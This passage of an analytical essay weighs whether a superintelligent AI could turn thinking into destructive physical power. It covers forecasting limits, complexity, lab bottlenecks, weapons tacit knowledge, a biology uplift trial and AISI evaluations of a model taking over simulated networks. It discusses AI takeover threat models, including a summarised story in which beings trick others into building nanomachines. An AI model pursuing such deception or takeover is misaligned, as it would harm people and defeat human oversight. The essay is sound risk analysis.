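If human intelligence already varies widely, machines may extend the range less than the correction above assumes. If they only double the spread, the formula gives a correlation of 0.46 instead of 0.93. However, chess ratings are a poor guide to how widely human intelligence varies, because much of the difference between a grandmaster and a beginner comes from years of practice.

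Intelligence varies much more across species than among people. Grace points out that elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them, and AI Impacts makes the same point about elephants and beetles. An elephant's intelligence gives it no way to attack large numbers of gnats. Humans can spray gnats with insecticide and can therefore destroy far more of them than elephants can, but humans don't rule gnats either and haven't eliminated them.

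## What better thinking alone can work out

Comparisons among people and among species can't test the claim in premise 3 that power keeps rising above the human level. Another approach is to ask how much better than the best human anything could be at particular tasks. Grace calls this room for improvement "headroom". She guesses that there is a lot of it, but says this isn't obvious.

### Tasks with and without room above humans

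Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because a careful child can always force a draw. A superintelligence could do no better against that child than another careful child could. Grace gives forks as an example of a tool with little headroom. If forks are already 95 percent as good as they can be, even a perfect designer could make them only about 5 percent better. Making explosions larger may also bring little benefit, as the retirement of the largest bombs suggests.

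Grace expects much more headroom where people use clumsy methods. Humans can hold only a few digits in their heads, so someone could have predicted before calculators existed that machines would be far faster at arithmetic. She suspects that she uses intuitions about how water flows to think about economics, which is probably not the best method. She also expects headroom in tasks limited by thinking time, where finishing twice as fast is twice as good.

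Contests are harder to classify. Extra skill stays valuable as long as the opponent keeps improving, but if both sides improve equally, neither gains. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, and verdicts staying much the same. The same could happen between attackers and defenders who both have AI. If only the attacker has it, the result could be very one-sided.

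An upper limit on skill protects people from a stronger opponent only if they are already close to that limit. The strongest chess programs usually draw with one another from the normal starting position, which suggests that they are close to perfect play. They still beat every human, because humans are far from it.

Grace's remaining group is tasks that lack headroom because they are too hard. She mentions two reasons better performance can quickly become impossible. Chaos limits prediction, and computational complexity limits calculation.

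### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A forecaster who measures the starting state with an error of δ, and can tolerate an error of Δ, can see ahead for a time of roughly

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, which makes λ about 0.46 per day. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 15 days. The next 15 days would require another thousandfold improvement. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 73 orders of magnitude more accurate. For comparison, the observable universe is about 37 orders of magnitude wider than an atom.

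A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments and models, but it could not change how fast errors grow in the atmosphere. Under this formula, even enormous improvements in accuracy extend the forecast by only a modest amount of time.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found a doubling time of five days in an early computer model. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would gain 50 days instead of 15. More recent work the paper cites puts the limit for temperate regions at about 15 to 17 days.

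The formula may also overestimate the gain from better measurements. Small gusts and clouds change faster than large storms, so very small errors may grow faster than larger ones. Suppose the first halving of the measurement error extends the forecast by 1.5 days, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. The total gain would never exceed three days, however accurate the measurements became. Meteorologists call this kind of absolute limit the "real" butterfly effect.

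Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit by working backwards from past weather. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Ten-day errors fell by 86 percent on average. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted over a longer period, stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as the normal errors in measuring the atmosphere.

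Nobody can use this method to forecast next month's weather, because it requires knowing that weather already. The adjustments may also have corrected flaws in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, its errors fell most on the fourth day, by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast that day.

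Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports the same conclusion. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. A better fit therefore can't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. They then adjusted both together, but kept a change to the starting conditions only if it helped both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 percent to 10 percent, so some of the corrections probably reflect the real atmosphere.

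A deeper problem is that AI weather models seem to lack the process that is supposed to set the limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread from small scales to large ones, but very small errors did not show the expected rapid early growth. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) blame the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. The models learn how these motions affect large weather systems on average, without the errors that come with simulating them. In the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward one hour at a time, small errors grew much closer to the way physics predicts, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version that moves forward 24 hours at a time.

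Vonich and Hakim's adjusted forecasts matched real weather rather than another simulation, which they take as a sign that small errors affect large weather systems less than the theory assumes. The true limit of forecasting may well be longer than two weeks, but nobody has yet shown how to make such long forecasts before the weather happens.

Limits like this matter less for destruction than for prediction. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule in a gas, but engineers predict its pressure very accurately, and a weapon designer can choose a design whose effect doesn't depend on unpredictable details. A tiny push to a chaotic system can have huge effects later, but choosing a push with the intended effect requires the precise forecast that chaos prevents. An attacker would have to keep observing the system and correcting its course, which requires continuing access.

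### What complexity rules out

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 trips, 20 cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶, and 60 cities allow about 7 × 10⁷⁹, close to the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods avoid checking every trip, but every known exact method still needs time that grows exponentially with the number of cities in the hardest cases. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for all cases, though nobody has proved it.

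Greater speed helps with such problems about as little as better measurement helps predict chaotic systems. If each extra city doubles the time required, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

However, this limit applies to finding the exact answer in the hardest cases. In 1976 the mathematician Nicos Christofides published a fast method for finding a trip at most 50 percent longer than the shortest one, as long as a detour through another city is never shorter than going direct. In practice, programs usually get within a few percent of the shortest trip, and researchers have found the exact shortest trip through 85,900 points, because real cases are rarely the hardest ones. Similarly, finding the best fold for a protein is as hard as the problem of the cities, even in simplified models, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most proteins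 well.

An estimate that a task is impossible may partly reflect the limits of one method, as happened in weather forecasting. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one earlier estimate implied that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed that a forecaster would search the past for a day almost identical to today. AI models instead learn general patterns from about 40 years of records, and on many measures they beat the best physics-based models.

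Good approximations are not always available. If the cost of travelling between cities can be any number, guaranteeing a trip within even a hundred times the lowest cost is as hard as finding the best one. Encryption is the most important case for security, because a key that is almost right does not decrypt the message. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine trying a billion billion per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. A superintelligence might find a mathematical shortcut, since nobody has proved there isn't one, but it would more likely look for a mistake in the software or persuade someone to reveal the key, as human intruders do.

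Complexity theory also doesn't show how close humans are to the limits. A delivery company's human planner can't find the perfect route either, and a machine that gets much closer than the planner still has an advantage. The theory rules out a machine that can solve every problem perfectly, but the argument about destructive capacity doesn't require one.

### General relativity from a falling apple

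A machine might also run out of evidence before it runs out of ability to think. Yudkowsky tried to show how far off that limit is in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story about a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. People receive about four million bits over six weeks or so, then study them for ten years before the next batch arrives. They work out that the bits encode pictures from a universe with different physics, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see. Eventually they learn how the senders think, persuade them to provide internet access, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines.

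The senders experience the whole takeover as three days, while humanity has half a billion years to plan it. Humanity is therefore about 60 billion times faster, which is six million times the speed-up that MIRI assumes. This makes the story as much about what a civilization could do with almost unlimited time to think as about what a clever mind could infer from little data.

Its most disputed claim is about our own universe. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", but the machine would be considering it seriously. The first frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

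Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from data. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But 20 well-chosen bits can pick out one possibility in a million, and a photograph contains millions of bits. He objects that people hear that a limit exists and assume it must be near human performance.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that most of those bits would be useless. A camera with 400 megapixels reveals hardly more than a toy camera if the lens cap is on. Three frames might be enough to infer that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that things can accelerate. After that, each new frame adds less, because it mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed.

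A video of two falling apples would seem to contradict Newton's theory that all masses attract one another, because the apples fall side by side without visibly moving together. The force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. A light breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In ten seconds, the attraction would move each apple about a nanometre towards the other, roughly ten times the width of an atom. titotal's figure of one atom's width is about ten times too small.

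The apple's downward acceleration has simpler explanations than Newton's. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. The evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to get, since it includes a shift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory, so a machine that inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they show.

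Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal takes him to mean that the machine would consider Newton's theory probable after three frames and general relativity fairly likely after seeing the apple and the grass. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be on its list of possible theories. The spaceship example supports him, because Einstein began from the idea that gravity feels the same as acceleration, and a mind that knew enough geometry might get from that idea to general relativity without more data. But it would also have many other theories and no way to tell which was true, and it would need the true one to build something that works.

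Einstein's work suggests that thinking can sometimes make progress without new evidence. In an argument reported by The Decoder, the AI researcher Tom Zahavy points out that observations had confirmed Newton's physics with extreme precision when Einstein replaced it. Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but he doubts it could find those assumptions, because AI models usually learn from the gap between their predictions and what happens, and that gap was almost zero. If he is right, the scarce resource was insight, and a more intelligent machine might have plenty of it. But Einstein also knew two centuries of physics, including the laws of electromagnetism, all of which rested on experiments.

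Real AI systems also start with this knowledge, and titotal accepts that none would have as little data as the one in the thought experiment. In practice, it matters more how much people have missed in the data they already have, which can be a lot. The AI weather models learned to beat physics-based forecasts from records that meteorologists already had.

### Mathematics and the cost of checking

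Mathematics is the clearest test of thinking alone, because it requires no new observations. The Decoder reports that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

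Few mathematicians, if any, could match that range. If most of the manuscripts turn out to be correct, they are strong evidence that the best humans are far from the limit in a field that consists almost entirely of thinking. That would support premise 3 for cognitive work and count against the view that progress will stop at the human level.

Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about weapons, because mathematical answers are quick to check. Suppose a system finds a correct answer once in every 10,000 attempts. If a computer can check each attempt in a second, the system will typically succeed within a few hours. If each check takes a month in a laboratory, 10,000 attempts would take more than 800 years. A system can also use fast checks to practise, so it improves most quickly in fields where mistakes waste the least time. To do as well with slow checks, it would need to be right far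 more often on its first attempts.

A mathematician can also start from a set of axioms and work out what follows, while a weapon designer has to work with the actual properties of materials or living things. If nobody has measured the relevant property, flawless reasoning may lead to a device that doesn't work.

Some routes to destruction depend less on physical tests. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program can often run a copy and see at once whether an attack works, so hacking is much closer to mathematics than to making weapons. Some weapon designs may also depend only on properties that scientists have already measured, in which case a simulation could replace many of the tests.

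In politics, a system can get quick feedback on small things but almost none on large ones. It could try thousands of versions of a message on thousands of people and learn within a day which one persuades them. But nobody can rerun a coup or a war under the same conditions to find out whether another strategy would have worked. People also react to what they notice, so a method of manipulation that works on the first thousand people may fail on the next million once newspapers have explained it.

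## Experiments, materials and time as limits on invention

Premise 5 requires an intelligent system to turn its advantage in thinking into physical effects. Before a new weapon can harm anyone, its inventor has to develop the idea into a working device. A much better thinker could do this much faster if the work is mostly thinking, but would save less time if it is mostly experiments, manufacturing and waiting.

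### Kelly's criticism of "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, thinks that people who expect sudden technological leaps from AI confuse intelligence with work. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), he calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He was replying to a scenario in which an AI takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later has the parts for a device that can build more advanced ones. Kelly imagines that people recognize a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, and he says "not much" would happen the next day.

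Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data, and getting it takes experiments that last days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the thing it represents, but someone still has to test it against the real thing, which moves at its own pace. Kelly expects a superintelligent AI to speed up science, and denies only that discoveries would be instant.

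The first step of the scenario Kelly mocked has since partly come true, because AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most proteins by computation alone. But it learned to do this from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over half a century, which supports Kelly's point about data. His collider example is too strong, because physicists predicted the Higgs boson from theory in 1964, although they needed the Large Hadron Collider to confirm 48 years later that it existed.

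Kelly doesn't estimate how much faster science would become, so "not instant" could mean that a new weapon takes a month or fifty years.

### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

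He borrows a concept from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots is useless if it has run out of planes. Amodei asks what would run short if intelligence were plentiful, and suggests five limits:

1. The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and machines take time to react, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
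3. Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system than people can today.
4. Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow down even inventions that work well.
5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Given time, an intelligent system could find ways around some of them, for instance by developing a test on cells to replace an experiment on live animals. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't show that such shortcuts exist or how long they would take to find.

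The fourth limit works differently for weapons. Clinical trials take up much of the time needed to develop a drug. A weapon developer who ignores the law can skip them but has to hide the work, which causes other delays.

Amodei guesses that AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He estimates that major discoveries, often new ways to measure or alter living things, happen about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that the discoveries come from skill rather than lengthy trial and error. Many could also have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

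This evidence is only suggestive. Successful researchers attract more money, equipment and students, so their repeated success doesn't come from skill alone. A discovery that looks obvious afterwards may have depended on other work from the intervening years. Amodei also has a commercial interest in high estimates of what AI can do.

Other writers who take his goal seriously think it depends on laboratory methods. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that compressing decades of biology into years would require much faster experiments and better datasets. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, argues that the instruments are the problem. The best way to study a white blood cell that is chasing bacteria is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once, which records only one moment of a continuous process. According to Plesa, existing instruments can be fast,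 leave the cell alive or measure many things, but none does all three. A more intelligent biologist might invent a better instrument, but would still have to build it and collect the measurements.

Amodei has since kept his tenfold estimate for biology and become more confident about AI's effect on AI research. In 2024 he thought AI would probably help create better AI, but less than people might imagine, because other factors would limit progress. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that this feedback loop "has already started" and would accelerate rapidly. He still warned that the response time of the physical world might limit such systems. In August 2026 he repeated the tenfold estimate, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. The two positions are compatible because a faster loop improves or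 speeds up AI's reasoning but doesn't make cells grow faster.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A simple formula shows how much the slow steps matter. Suppose thinking takes up a share f of the time a project needs, and everything else takes up the remaining 1 − f. If a machine does the thinking s times faster, the thinking takes f/s and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of

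S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about dividing a program's work among many processors. However large s becomes, S can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

| Share of the project that is thinking (f) | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 100 times faster | Thought 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
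| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If half of the time on a project is spent thinking, making thought ten thousand times faster only doubles the project's speed. If thinking takes 90% of the time, MIRI's nation of fast-thinking scientists would make about ten weeks of progress every week instead of two hundred years. At 99%, they would still make almost two years of progress every week.

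Once thought is fast, speeding it up further adds little. At f = 0.9, going from 100 times to 10,000 times human speed raises S only from 9.2 to 10. Reducing the share of other work from 10 percent to 1 percent, while thought stays at 10,000 times human speed, raises S from 10 to 99. Predicting how fast a superintelligence could invent things therefore requires a much more accurate estimate of f than of s. Nobody has measured f for weapons research or science in general. Amodei's tenfold estimate corresponds to an f of about 0.9, if his millions of fast copies make the thinking take almost no time.

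Some kinds of thinking may speed up more than others. TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, suggests that if AI stopped gaining new kinds of ability, some tasks might go 10 or 100 times faster while experiment design and conceptual understanding improved only a little. Suppose that thinking takes up 90 percent of the time in a project. If a ninth of that thinking becomes twice as fast and the rest becomes ten thousand times faster, the whole project goes about 6.7 times faster, compared with about 10 times if all the thinking became ten thousand times faster.

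The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another. When thinking and other work happen at the same time, the slower of the two determines when the project finishes, so faster thinking may save no time. For the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, Los Alamos had everything ready except the uranium by early May 1945, but the last of the uranium was not ready until late July. A cleverer designer could not have delivered the bomb sooner without also improving the plants that produced the uranium. Those plants and the ones that made plutonium accounted for more than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, compared with about 4 percent for Los Alamos.

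Laboratories can run thousands of projects in parallel, which increases total progress without making any one project shorter. If every project needs two years of experiments, no number of laboratories can finish one in a year. Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. The average rate would be at least as high in the first case, so his objection is about delay. Anyone developing a new weapon needs only one project to succeed, but that project will take at least as long as its slowest experiments, and defenders have at least that long to notice it.

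### MIRI's reply: fewer tests and faster ones

*The Problem* accepts much of this. A car a hundred times faster wouldn't make a grocery trip a hundred times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the store. Similarly, a civilization that thinks ten thousand times faster can't necessarily develop technology ten thousand times faster.

MIRI replies that intelligent inventors can reduce the amount of testing they need. Google's software developers try several designs a day because each test is quick. Designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. A mind that thinks much faster than a human would find every physical test slow, so it would plan and simulate every project the way those designers do. It would also prefer very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which could complete experiments far faster than human-sized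 equipment.

In the formula, simulation and planning raise f because thinking replaces physical work. Suppose a project needs 50 weeks of thinking and 50 weeks of tests. If thinking becomes ten thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 50 weeks. Now suppose another 4,000 weeks of thinking at human speed would eliminate 40 weeks of tests. No human team would accept that trade, but the fast thinker would finish all 4,050 weeks of thinking in less than three days and the whole project in a little over ten weeks. A very fast thinker can therefore use extremely inefficient ways of avoiding experiments, so today's value of f may underestimate how much physical work thinking could replace.

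Small, fast experiments shorten the remainder instead. If each test takes a tenth as long, a project with f = 0.9 goes about 99 times faster rather than 10 times. An inventor who ran fewer and faster tests could in principle get much closer to MIRI's picture.

How far simulations can replace experiments depends on what people have already measured. Engineers can simulate a probe's flight because physicists have studied gravity for centuries, but engineers still shake, heat and freeze the hardware before launch. The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992 and has since checked its arsenal with simulations and smaller experiments. It can check those simulations against data from the more than a thousand nuclear tests it had already carried out. When nobody has tested the thing being simulated, the results may be precise but wrong, however intelligent the simulation's designer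 is.

Very small experiments can be fast, but their results may not apply at larger scales. Bacteria can divide within half an hour, so an experiment on them can finish in a day, while one on mice may take months. But a result in bacteria may not hold in mice or people. Someone who needs to know what happens in a human body or a full-sized machine eventually has to test something that works at the same speed.

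Weapon makers may be able to test less than other inventors. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and works reliably, whereas an attacker might accept a device that fails half the time. Less testing makes an attempt faster but less likely to succeed. The attacker can make up for a high failure rate by trying repeatedly, but only if nobody stops them after the first attempt.

### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

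Some of what inventors need is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied its role in nuclear weapons design, partly by interviewing American designers, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers said their work required judgement as well as calculation. Their computer models left things out, and people learned from colleagues and tests which discrepancies mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing stopped and the experienced designers retired, the skill could fade. A later generation might then have to partly reinvent nuclear weapons, even if it had the documents.

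History partly supports them. Soviet spies obtained detailed information on the American bomb, yet the Soviet Union did not test its own until 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but its first test came more than five years after it decided to build a bomb in January 1947. If written knowledge were most of what building a bomb required, both countries should have been much faster than the Manhattan Project. But they also had less money and industry to spare after the war, and the Soviet programme was short of uranium, so tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay.

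A clearer case came in the 2000s, when the United States needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old warheads. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the government had kept few records of how to make it, and almost everyone who had made it had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process but still had trouble, because the original material had depended on a feature of the old process that the original workers, like the cooks who prepare manioc, had not known was important.

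There is also evidence that design depends less on tacit knowledge than manufacture does. From 1964 to 1967, an American weapons laboratory at Livermore had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design an atomic bomb using only public information, and it judged their design credible. The physicists did not have to make the fissile material or build the device, the steps that require most of the money and much of the practical skill. Every country that has pursued nuclear weapons for long enough, with enough resources and without giving up under pressure, has obtained them. The evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge has delayed such programmes is much clearer than the evidence that it has prevented them.

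In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that most biological weapons programmes achieved much less than their budgets and staff would suggest, mainly because of how they organized their work. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but secrecy kept many of them from learning what colleagues elsewhere had found out. Written instructions were not enough for a new Soviet plant to make a weapon that older plants already produced. Managers had to bring in experienced staff, and success still took years.

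The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, another of her cases, had money and scientifically trained members, but its biological attacks killed nobody. It did make the nerve gas sarin, which it used to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members worked in secret, under leaders who expected quick results, and could not openly ask outside experts for help. Criminals can avoid the delays caused by regulation, but having to hide their work slows them down in other ways.

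An AI system might avoid some of these problems. It could keep a complete record of every experiment, and its copies would not retire or withhold results from one another unless someone designed them to. It could also advise a small group that was afraid to consult an outside expert. But records contain only what somebody noticed and measured. If success depends on how a technician holds a tool, or on an impurity that nobody has detected, the system would have to learn this through experiments, as people do.

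### A randomized trial with novices

Amodei worries that an AI could talk a person of average ability through a complicated biological process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. If so, practical advice could partly replace years of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this idea. LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

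The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to complete five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Staff trained them in safety but didn't teach them how to do the tasks. The judges did not know who had used AI.

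Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant, so the trial provides no evidence that AI made beginners much more likely to finish.

The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. With that success rate, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore did an unplanned further analysis that combined evidence from all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, and 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading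 at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Experts and skilled forecasters had expected a much larger effect, predicting on average that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling. The two results may not conflict, because they may have covered different tasks. Hong and colleagues note that most earlier public studies tested written plans or information searches rather than laboratory work.

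Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn a technique better by watching someone perform it than by reading instructions. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners because it relies on tacit knowledge, but it was the easiest of the core tasks, and 55 percent of the internet group managed it. In a harder task, participants had to choose the right materials from a long list, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Better models could fix that, because the missing knowledge was explicit.

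Some things were also easier in the trial than they would be outside a study. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. But they could use AI only during study hours, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to examine. The models are now more than a year old and much weaker than the best current ones. The result is good evidence about beginners in the summer of 2025, but not about what experts could do with the same models or beginners with newer ones.

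### AI systems in automated laboratories

A study of novices is a poor test of what AI can do when trained people carry out the laboratory work. *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), by Kyle Swanson and colleagues, describes a team of AI agents that designed 92 small antibody fragments against the virus that causes Covid-19. The agents did most of the design work with brief guidance from human researchers, who then made and tested the fragments using laboratory skills that Hong's participants lacked. Two of the fragments bound to recent variants of the virus better than the existing fragments they were based on.

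Robots can supply some of that skill too. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had used the model GPT-5 to choose experiments for an automated laboratory. The goal was to find a cheaper way to make a harmless fluorescent protein without living cells. The laboratory ran each round of experiments, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40 percent below the previous best. People still prepared materials and supervised the equipment, and the companies showed the saving for only one protein.

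This experiment fits Amodei's distinction between parallel work and unavoidable delay. Testing the mixtures one at a time, at four hours each, would have taken more than 16 years. Robots instead tested about 6,000 in each of six rounds, but the rounds had to run one after another because each depended on the results of the last. A more intelligent system might have needed only two or three rounds, but even instant thinking would not have made any round shorter. The problem also suited automation unusually well, because the tests were small, cheap and identical in form, and a machine could measure the result within hours.

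Automated laboratories can also misidentify what they have made. In 2023 a paper on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that the laboratory had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that it had made no new materials, partly because the automated analysis had misidentified what was in the samples. Fast experiments are useful only if their measurements are reliable, because an error in one round can affect every later round.

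AI can make other discoveries without a laboratory, by searching existing data. Anthropic announced one in September 2026. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers had about 950 AI agents search a huge DNA database, and the agents found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. The search was almost entirely thinking, but Anthropic's experts don't know what the system does, and finding out will probably take experiments.

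Some observers expect experiments to speed up as well. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, predicts that robots with dexterous hands will handle mice and slice tissue, and that AI models will run fully automated laboratories in a continuous cycle of experiment and analysis. This forecast comes from an opinion column, but such changes would shorten the slow part of biological research. A laboratory that ran day and night could do far more experiments, because it would operate 168 hours a week instead of 40, but it would not make a three-week cell culture grow any faster.

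## How a system without a body can act on the physical world

Even a system that has designed a working weapon has to get a person or a machine to build and use it. An AI system runs on computers in a data centre, and all it can do directly is send signals. These have physical effects only when a machine or a person responds to them.

An agent without a body can still do harm. Companies have no bodies, but they dig mines and build missiles because the law lets them own property, sign contracts and hire people. These rights are affordances, meaning the access, rights, tools and permissions that others give an agent. Grace argues that an AI system's power would depend on its affordances, just as a person's power depends on whether they are employed, paid, a citizen or the president.

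A system could act on the physical world through software, money, persuasion, people it hires or deceives, robots, or authority that people willingly give it, but each of these routes needs something besides intelligence.

### Software

Software can do physical harm wherever it controls machinery. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked around a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant in about 2009. The plant's controls had no internet connection, so the people behind the worm needed somebody to carry it inside, knowingly or not. A software attack requires a connection to the target, a weakness in its security and enough computing power. To do physical harm, the attacker must also reach computers that control machinery.

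The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how far AI models get once they are connected to a network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average. It failed on a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, which includes industrial controls. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle industrial equipment.

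A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It took over the first network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first network could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

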